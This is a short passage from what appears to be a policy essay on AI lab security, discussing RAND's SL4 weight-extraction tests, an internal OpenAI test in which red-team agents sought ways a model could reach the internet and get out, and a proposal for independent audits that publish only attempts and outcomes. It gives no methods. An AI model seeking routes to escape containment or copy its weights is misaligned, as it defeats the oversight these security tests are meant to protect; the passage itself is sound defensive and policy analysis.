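RAND's SL4 includes a more direct test, in which people and automated tools repeatedly try to extract the weights. OpenAI ran a similar test when its red-team agents tried to reach the internet, but that test was internal, and the agents were looking for ways a model could get out rather than ways to extract a file of a terabyte or more. No leading laboratory appears to have published the result of an independent attempt to copy its weights.

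Laboratories have a fair reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed description of their defences would help an attacker. RAND accepts that companies hold information they can't responsibly share, but warns that one security team's mistaken view could harm people far outside the company. An outside team could see the details in private and publish only what it attempted and whether it succeeded. After a test with a dummy weight file, for example, it could report that five people tried for a month and got 2% of the file out before somebody stopped them. A regulator would learn more from that report than from any of the commitments published so far, and it would reveal little to a rival about how to break in.
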